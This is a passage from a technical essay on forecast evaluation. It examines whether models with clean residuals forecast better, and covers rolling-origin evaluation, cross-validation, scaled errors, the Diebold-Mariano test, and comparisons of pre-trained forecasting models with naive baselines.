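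The trigger responded too easily to noise. It picked the best of many models on only 12 observations, which exaggerates the winner's advantage, and with lower thresholds the error was up to 3.4% higher than with monthly searches. When Katz kept the trigger but used the AIC-type criterion to choose the replacement, scaled error was lower than with the eight-month schedule at every horizon tested, from 3 to 18 months, but only by 0.001 to 0.002. Switching directly to the model that did best on the 12 observations gave a larger gain at 18 months (0.0043, or 0.4%) but a loss at three months.

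Katz also tried triggering searches with a tracking signal, which divides a smoothed average of the model's recent errors by a smoothed average of their absolute values. The signal is near 1 or -1 when the errors all have the same sign. It led to about nine searches per series, and the forecasts were no more accurate than when searching every four months, which also takes nine. The signal starts at 1 or -1 after every search, so three errors in a row with the same sign are enough to trigger another, which happens a quarter of the time with random errors. The result is evidence against this design, but a signal with a better starting value and a calibrated limit might do better.

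Evidence from held-back data was more useful than evidence from the fit. In simulated series whose pattern changed over time, the gap on held-back data had an average correlation of 0.34 with the current model's later errors, while a measure based on how well each form fitted the data used to estimate it had a correlation of 0.03. Katz did not test residual autocorrelation as a trigger. Katz also chose the thresholds on the same M4 series used to compare the policies, so the small differences between the policies are exploratory.

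In further simulations, the best policy depended on the type of disturbance. After a permanent level shift, searching for a model every month was most accurate. When additive outliers affected 3% of observations, searching only when triggered gave errors 11% smaller than searching monthly, because a search on contaminated data often picks a bad model.

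## Do models with cleaner residuals forecast better?

Models with cleaner residuals sometimes forecast better, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Removing a large, stable autocorrelation improves one-step forecasts, as calculated in an earlier section. A direct test would sort many models by whether they pass a residual check and compare the two groups on new data. The best-known studies instead compared ways of choosing a model, and they found opposite results for business series and for rivers.

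### The M-Competition series

The Box-Jenkins method requires forecasters to keep changing a model until its residuals look random. *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997) reviews three large comparisons in which the resulting models were less accurate overall than simple methods that nobody had checked this way. Exponential smoothing beat them, and so, by a smaller margin, did the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data. One of the comparisons, the 1982 M-Competition, used 1,001 series but tried Box-Jenkins on only 111 of them, because an expert needed about an hour to build each model.

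To find the cause, Makridakis and Hibon ran an automatic Box-Jenkins program, which had matched the expert on those 111 series, on all 1,001 and varied one step at a time. Adjusting for seasonality first made the forecasts slightly more accurate, as did taking logarithms. The treatment of trend mattered most. Box-Jenkins models remove a trend by differencing, but four alternatives that let the trend fade further into the forecast were all consistently more accurate.

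Residuals only cover one step ahead, so they can't reveal a fault that grows with the horizon. If 60 values come from a random walk without drift, the naive and drift forecasts both leave white noise residuals. But the drift forecast estimates a slope that should be zero. The variance of that estimate is 1/59 of the shock variance, and the forecast multiplies any error in it by the horizon. Compared with the naive forecast, this raises the mean squared error (MSE) by 1.7% at one step ahead and by 31% at 18 steps.

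Makridakis and Hibon then skipped model selection and fitted the same model to every seasonally adjusted series, regardless of its autocorrelations. An autoregression on one previous value, an autoregression on two, and an ARMA model with one autoregressive and one moving average weight were each at least as accurate as the Box-Jenkins choice. Pure moving average models did worse than the Box-Jenkins choice at short horizons and better at long ones. Makridakis and Hibon conclude that accurate forecasting doesn't require random residuals.

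That conclusion goes further than the results. The paper did not compare accuracy by test result, and says it might be interesting to test how non-random residuals affect accuracy. Many of its fixed models may have had clean residuals anyway, or residuals that were not clean but would still have passed a test. With 50 residuals, a test of a single lag at the 5% level detects an autocorrelation of 0.2 only about 29% of the time.

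The result fits the earlier calculation of how much modeling a leftover pattern improves a forecast. If an autoregression on one past value leaves out a partial autocorrelation of 0.15 at lag 2, adding the second lag would lower the MSE by 2.25%, but estimating its weight from 50 observations would raise the MSE by about 2%. On short series, a forecaster can therefore ignore a pattern of this size and lose almost no accuracy.

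### Thirty rivers

Studies of river flow favour checking the residuals. McLeod summarises one that covered 30 rivers, each with 37 to 64 years of monthly flows. The researchers held back the last three years of each series and compared one-step forecasts of those 36 months. The most accurate forecasts came from periodic autoregressions, which have separate weights for each calendar month. With one lag, the model for the logarithm of the flow in month $m$ of year $r$ is

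$$z_{r,m} - \mu_m = \phi_m\,(z_{r,m-1} - \mu_{m-1}) + a_{r,m}$$

where $\mu_m$ is that month's average and $a_{r,m}$ is the shock. January's flow may be a good guide to February's while March's is a poor guide to April's, and an ordinary autoregression has to use the same weight for both.

The best forecasts came from using the fewest lags per month needed to pass the residual checks. A second approach was to test all 4,096 combinations of 12 lags for each month and keep the one with the best score on an information criterion. This produced larger models and much worse forecasts. With at most 61 years of data per month, a search that wide will find combinations that fit by chance.

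Standard seasonal ARMA models didn't forecast very well either, and McLeod's test for periodic correlation gives a likely reason. Let $\hat r_m(1)$ be the correlation, across $N$ years, between the residuals of month $m$ and those of the month before. The statistic is

$$S = N\sum_{m=1}^{12} \hat r_m^2(1)$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom if the model is adequate. The 5% critical value is 21.03. In McLeod's simulations with 17 years of data, the test gave false alarms only 1.6% to 3.2% of the time, so if anything it passes too many models.

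The Saugeen River model from the first section passed all of Box and Jenkins's checks but failed this test, with a score of 59.6. With 62 years of data, correlations of 0.28, positive in some months and negative in others, would give that score. After allowing for chance, they account for about 6% of the MSE. Two of four economic series from Wisconsin also failed, with scores of 25.4 and 36.8, but McLeod didn't check whether periodic models forecast them better.

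The river study supports residual checks more strongly than the M-Competition counts against them, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The periodic autoregression has fixed monthly averages, while the seasonal ARMA model lets the seasonal pattern drift, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

McLeod also uses the rivers to argue against combining forecasts from an adequate and an inadequate model. The periodic autoregression alone had a smaller MSE than its combination with the seasonal ARMA model for at least 17 of the 30 rivers. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance 29% of the time. The result gives no reason to expect combining to improve forecasts, but it doesn't show that combining makes them worse.

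In a second study, of inflows to a Canadian reservoir, three models that each had a known gap produced forecasts with root mean squared errors (RMSE) of 0.279, 0.301 and 0.389. McLeod reports an RMSE of 0.136 for their simple average, which is hard to believe. Averaging three forecasts with unrelated errors would give 0.189. Forecasts of the same inflow normally have positively related errors, because the same unexpected changes affect all of them, and that would raise the RMSE above 0.189. Combining the models may well have helped, but probably by much less than reported.

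### Clean residuals from flexible models

A model can have clean residuals because it has captured the pattern in a series or because it has fitted the noise. Suppose a series is pure white noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a forecaster fits an autoregression with $k$ weights to $T$ observations. In large samples, approximately,

$$\text{average squared residual} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right), \qquad \text{forecast MSE} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{T}\right)$$

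With 30 weights and 100 observations, the residuals have an MSE of $0.7\sigma^2$ and the forecasts have an MSE of $1.3\sigma^2$, almost twice as large. Forecasting with the mean would give an MSE of $1.01\sigma^2$. Yet the large model's residuals look clean, because least squares makes them nearly uncorrelated with each of the 30 past values. A neural network with thousands of weights can even reproduce its training data almost exactly.

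*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the same asymmetry. Underfitted models leave autocorrelation in their residuals and overfitted ones don't, so a Ljung-Box test can detect only underfitting. The paper suggests running the test on errors from data the model has not seen. That is a better check for missed patterns, but detecting that a model has fitted noise requires comparing the size of those errors with a baseline's.

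### Training a second model on the errors

If large neural forecasters leave a pattern in their errors, a second model could learn it. Biswas, Elahi and colleagues (2026) tried this on eight benchmark datasets in *One Step Closer to Ground Truth*. They trained a neural network called iTransformer to forecast up to 720 steps ahead, computed its errors on the training data, and trained a second network of the same type to predict them. They then subtracted 5% of the predicted error from the original forecast. They report very large improvements, such as a drop in MSE from 0.148 to 0.017 for electricity use 96 steps ahead.

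They also report that a Ljung-Box test rejected white noise on all eight datasets, with p-values below one in a million. This is weaker evidence of a usable pattern than it looks, because multi-step forecast errors are autocorrelated anyway, as an earlier section showed. Their method also adds autocorrelation. The forecasting window moved forward one step at a time, so most observations received many forecasts from different starting dates, and they averaged these overlapping forecasts before computing the error.

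As a control, Biswas and colleagues shuffled the errors into random order and trained the second network again. Its prediction error was about the same. On one dataset of transformer temperatures, the MSE at 96 steps was 10.4 with shuffled errors and 9.8 with errors in their true order. On another, the MSE was lower with shuffled errors, at 24.6 against 29.6. A shuffled series has no pattern over time, so the second network had apparently learned little about the order of the errors.

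Accuracy got worse when they corrected the forecasts with the shuffled version, and they take this as proof that the real version had learned a pattern. But the reported gains are too large for a correction that subtracts only 5% of the predicted error. Even if the second network predicted every error perfectly, 95% of each error would remain, and the MSE would fall only to $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of its original value. The reported fall from 0.148 to 0.017 is a reduction of 89%, which would require predicted errors at least 13 times as large as the real ones.

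Their results for other correction sizes don't fit either. For a fixed set of predictions, the MSE is a quadratic function of the share subtracted. They report an MSE of 0.148 with no correction, 0.062 with a 70% correction and 0.114 with the full correction. A quadratic through those three points gives about 0.13 for a 5% correction, not 0.017. Something other than the described correction must have produced the improvement, perhaps a difference in how they evaluated the two sets of forecasts. The study therefore doesn't establish that autocorrelated errors in neural forecasts are worth modelling.

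### Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation measures what residuals can't, which is how a method would have done if someone had actually used it. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces it to a 2000 article by Tashman. The steps are:

1. Choose a first origin, the latest date whose data the forecaster may use.
2. Fit the method to the data up to that date and forecast the next $h$ values.
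3. Record the forecast errors.
4. Move the origin forward one period and repeat until the data run out.

Ten years of monthly data with a first forecast origin at the end of year seven give 36 one-step errors and 25 twelve-step errors. The training data can grow with each step or cover a fixed number of recent periods; *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a statistical software package, illustrates both options. A fixed window makes sense if old data no longer resemble current data.

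Step 2 has to include every choice that depends on the data. If a forecaster picks a transformation, removes outliers or adds weights after looking at the residuals of all ten years, the forecast from year seven uses information from years eight to ten.

Pre-trained forecasting models need this kind of evaluation because they have no residuals in the usual sense. A model such as Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026 with about 330 million parameters, learns from a huge collection of other series and then forecasts a new one without estimating anything from it. Running it over past dates gives genuine forecast errors only if its training data didn't include those dates.

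Often nobody can be sure that a pre-trained model was not trained on the test data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a 2025 count by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pre-trained models, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training collection. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. The safest test uses values that occurred after training ended. In such a test on 101 macroeconomic series, Ebrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

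### When ordinary cross-validation works

Unlike rolling-origin evaluation, which tests a model on only part of the series, ordinary cross-validation tests it on every observation. The forecaster divides the observations at random into, say, ten groups, fits the model to nine, measures the errors on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once.

The obvious objection is that the model learns from values on both sides of the ones it has to predict. For a random walk, the average of the two neighbouring values misses a held-out value by

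$$y_t - \frac{y_{t-1} + y_{t+1}}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1}}{2}$$

which has a variance of half the shock variance. The best real forecast has twice that MSE. A method that fits a flexible curve through time would therefore look far more accurate under cross-validation than it could ever be in use.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed in 2018 that ordinary cross-validation is valid for a purely autoregressive model if its errors are uncorrelated. Each row of data contains a value to predict and the $p$ values before it, and the forecaster assigns whole rows to groups at random. If the model includes enough lags, the error in one row is uncorrelated with the errors in the others, so training on neighbouring rows doesn't make the model look more accurate than it is. If the model leaves out a lag that matters, the errors in neighbouring rows are correlated, and cross-validation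 underestimates the true forecast error.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends using the Ljung-Box test on a model's residuals to check whether cross-validation is safe. *lassopack* points out that cross-validation is also safe for an autoregression with too many lags, provided nothing else is badly wrong with the model, because its errors are uncorrelated. A forecaster can therefore start with more lags than necessary, confirm that the residuals pass the test, and use cross-validation to decide how many lags to keep.

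If the residuals fail the diagnostic tests, one option is to leave a gap around each test value. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that tests one value at a time and drops the $l$ observations on each side of it from the training data. With $l = 3$, the training data excludes the test value and its six nearest neighbours. A gap doesn't help if the series changes over time, because the model is still trained on later years. Rolling-origin evaluation is better in that case.

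### Scaled errors

Errors in tonnes and errors in dollars can't be averaged, so comparisons across many series need a common scale. The usual measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute residual of the seasonal naive forecast on the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{|y_{T+1} - \hat y_{T+1|T}| + \dots + |y_{T+H} - \hat y_{T+H|T}|}{H\,q}, \qquad q = \frac{|y_{m+1} - y_1| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

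For series without a season, $m$ is 1 and the denominator comes from the naive forecast. If the naive forecast missed by 20 units on average in the past and a new method misses by 15 on average, the new method's MASE is 0.75.

A method can have a MASE above 1 and still match or beat the naive forecast. For a nonseasonal series, the denominator averages one-step errors, while the numerator may average errors up to a year ahead. On a random walk with normal shocks, the naive forecast is the best possible one, yet its MASE over horizons of 1 to 12 steps averages about 2.4. The fair comparison is with the baseline's MASE on the same dates. The denominator is also unreliable in short series. With 24 months of data and a yearly season, it averages only 12 differences.

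Agyemang, Rodrigo and Agbenyeavu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures*, compare forecast errors measured on different scales. They forecast monthly influenza cases in the United States for 2023 using neural networks, whose errors they measured on data rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an ARIMA model, whose errors they measured in cases. They report an MSE of 0.0433 for a Transformer network and about 875 million for ARIMA, and conclude that the neural networks are clearly superior. Over the series' range of about 151,000 cases, the Transformer's MSE corresponds to an RMSE of roughly 31,500 cases, against 29,600 for ARIMA.

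Agyemang and colleagues also report Theil's U, which is the RMSE divided by the sum of the root mean squares of the actual values and the forecasts. It therefore has no units and lies between 0 and 1. It was 0.466 for ARIMA and 0.469 for the Transformer, which is effectively a tie.

In the same study, the ARIMA model passed the Ljung-Box test (p = 0.34). An exponential smoothing model with trend and season failed it decisively and also forecast far worse, with a Theil's U of 0.787. The model with cleaner residuals forecast better, as one would hope, but this is limited evidence from one series and one test year. Even with clean residuals, the ARIMA model wasn't useful, because its RMSE for 2023 was almost three times the average monthly number of cases over the whole period.

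### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even on a common scale, one method may beat another by luck. The Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995, checks whether the difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. For each date, the forecaster subtracts one method's squared error from the other's:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

If the methods are equally accurate, these differences average zero in the long run. As *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives it, the statistic for $n$ forecasts made $h$ steps ahead is

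$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their autocovariance at lag $k$. The autocovariances allow for the overlap between multi-step errors. In a long series, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test rejects too often when there are few forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold published a correction in 1997, which *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies to a little over 200 inflation forecasts. It multiplies the statistic by

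$$\sqrt{\frac{n + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

For 36 forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is 0.68, so the statistic shrinks by about a third.

Realistic improvements are hard to confirm with this test. Suppose one method has independent normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and a second has the same errors plus an unrelated error that raises its MSE by 5%. A forecaster needs about 640 one-step errors to detect the difference four times out of five. With three years of monthly forecasts, the chance of detecting it is about 10%. Removing a residual pattern usually lowers MSE by only a few percent, so a forecaster can rarely prove from a single business series that doing so helped. The better evidence therefore comes from hundreds or thousands of series.

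*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network with the naive forecast for the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The naive forecast had a smaller average squared error than either network, with Diebold-Mariano statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the paper rightly stresses that this doesn't show the networks are as good as the naive forecast, because the test had too little power to separate them. If the true difference were as large as the estimate that gave the 1.35 statistic, confirming it reliably would take about 4,200 trading days, or more than 16 years.

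Autocorrelated errors weaken the Diebold-Mariano test further. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), some benchmark forecasts had strongly autocorrelated errors and were less accurate than an autoregression at short horizons, but the test failed to reject equal accuracy. The test can therefore fail to detect that a baseline is less accurate partly because the baseline's errors are badly autocorrelated.

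Prediction intervals are difficult to compare for a different reason. With 250 forecasts, only two or three outcomes should fall outside a 99% interval, so a measure such as the Winkler score depends mostly on width. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that the test then tends to favour the narrower interval whether or not it is better. In a simulated example of that size, it did so in 12% of samples.

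### Baselines against neural and pre-trained models

In recent benchmarks, pre-trained models have been more accurate on average. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three of them with statistical and neural methods, using results from the public benchmark GIFT-Eval. All three had a lower overall error than every other method listed. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) reports similar results for event counts from business and hospital processes. Most of the pre-trained models beat the seasonal naive forecast, and the exceptions were some small, older ones on one of the four datasets.

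The averages hide many series on which the baseline wins. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tested six pre-trained models on 30 datasets, each reduced to a single series. Their four classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The best pre-trained model beat the best classical method on 18 of the 30. The seasonal naive forecast was the most accurate classical method on seven datasets, more than either exponential smoothing or XGBoost. On those seven, the MASE was:

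| Series | Seasonal naive | Best pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.615 | 1.742 |
| Solar power, every 10 minutes | 1.133 | 1.339 |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.963 | 1.061 |
| Tourism, monthly | 1.108 | 1.364 |
| Electricity use, hourly | 0.454 | 0.369 |
| Road traffic, hourly | 0.698 | 0.429 |
| Transformer temperature, every 15 minutes | 1.239 | 0.824 |

The baseline's error was 7% to 19% lower on the first four and 23% to 63% higher on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the baseline, because the last column shows whichever of six models did best on the test data. Jerome and Simon used at most five test windows per series, so the smaller gaps could easily reverse. They also tried to predict which kind of method would do best from features such as series length and seasonal strength, but did worse than always guessing the most common outcome.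 They recommend starting with a pre-trained model if the series is short and seasonal, and otherwise running a short trial on the forecaster's own data.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided training-data contamination by simulating 7,200 new series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 observations each, and forecasting 12 steps ahead. Across the 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE in 16, automatic ARIMA in 10 and the baseline (seasonal naive for seasonal processes, naive for the rest) in four. TimesFM-3 was also the safest choice, because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. The baseline's error reached 5.65 times that of the best method, on a growth curve that was levelling off.

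TimesFM-3's results also show that a non-zero mean error isn't always a fault. One of the nine processes was a product with no sales in about 70% of periods. The model forecasts the median, which is close to zero for such a product, so its forecasts were on average well below actual sales. A check for bias would flag this, but the median minimizes expected absolute error, and forecasting zero in every period gave an even lower MASE. Averaging the model's predicted quantiles instead gave nearly unbiased forecasts, which a shop would need to decide how much to stock.

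The most direct evidence on residuals comes from one of the seasonal processes. The residuals of its seasonal naive forecast, which are the yearly changes, have autocorrelations of about 0.6 at lag 1 and 0.5 at lag 12, so the forecast would clearly fail a Ljung-Box test on all but very short series. It was still more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length, with a MASE of 1.01 to 1.05 against 1.12 to 1.32.

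A forecaster needed enough data to gain from the leftover pattern. With eight years of monthly values, automatic ARIMA modelled the pattern and had a MASE of about 0.89, at least 12% below the baseline's. With two years, the same procedure never chose a seasonal model, and its MASE of 2.28 was more than twice the baseline's. The result was similar with two years of data from an exponential smoothing process. Automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast, even though the true model was among its options.
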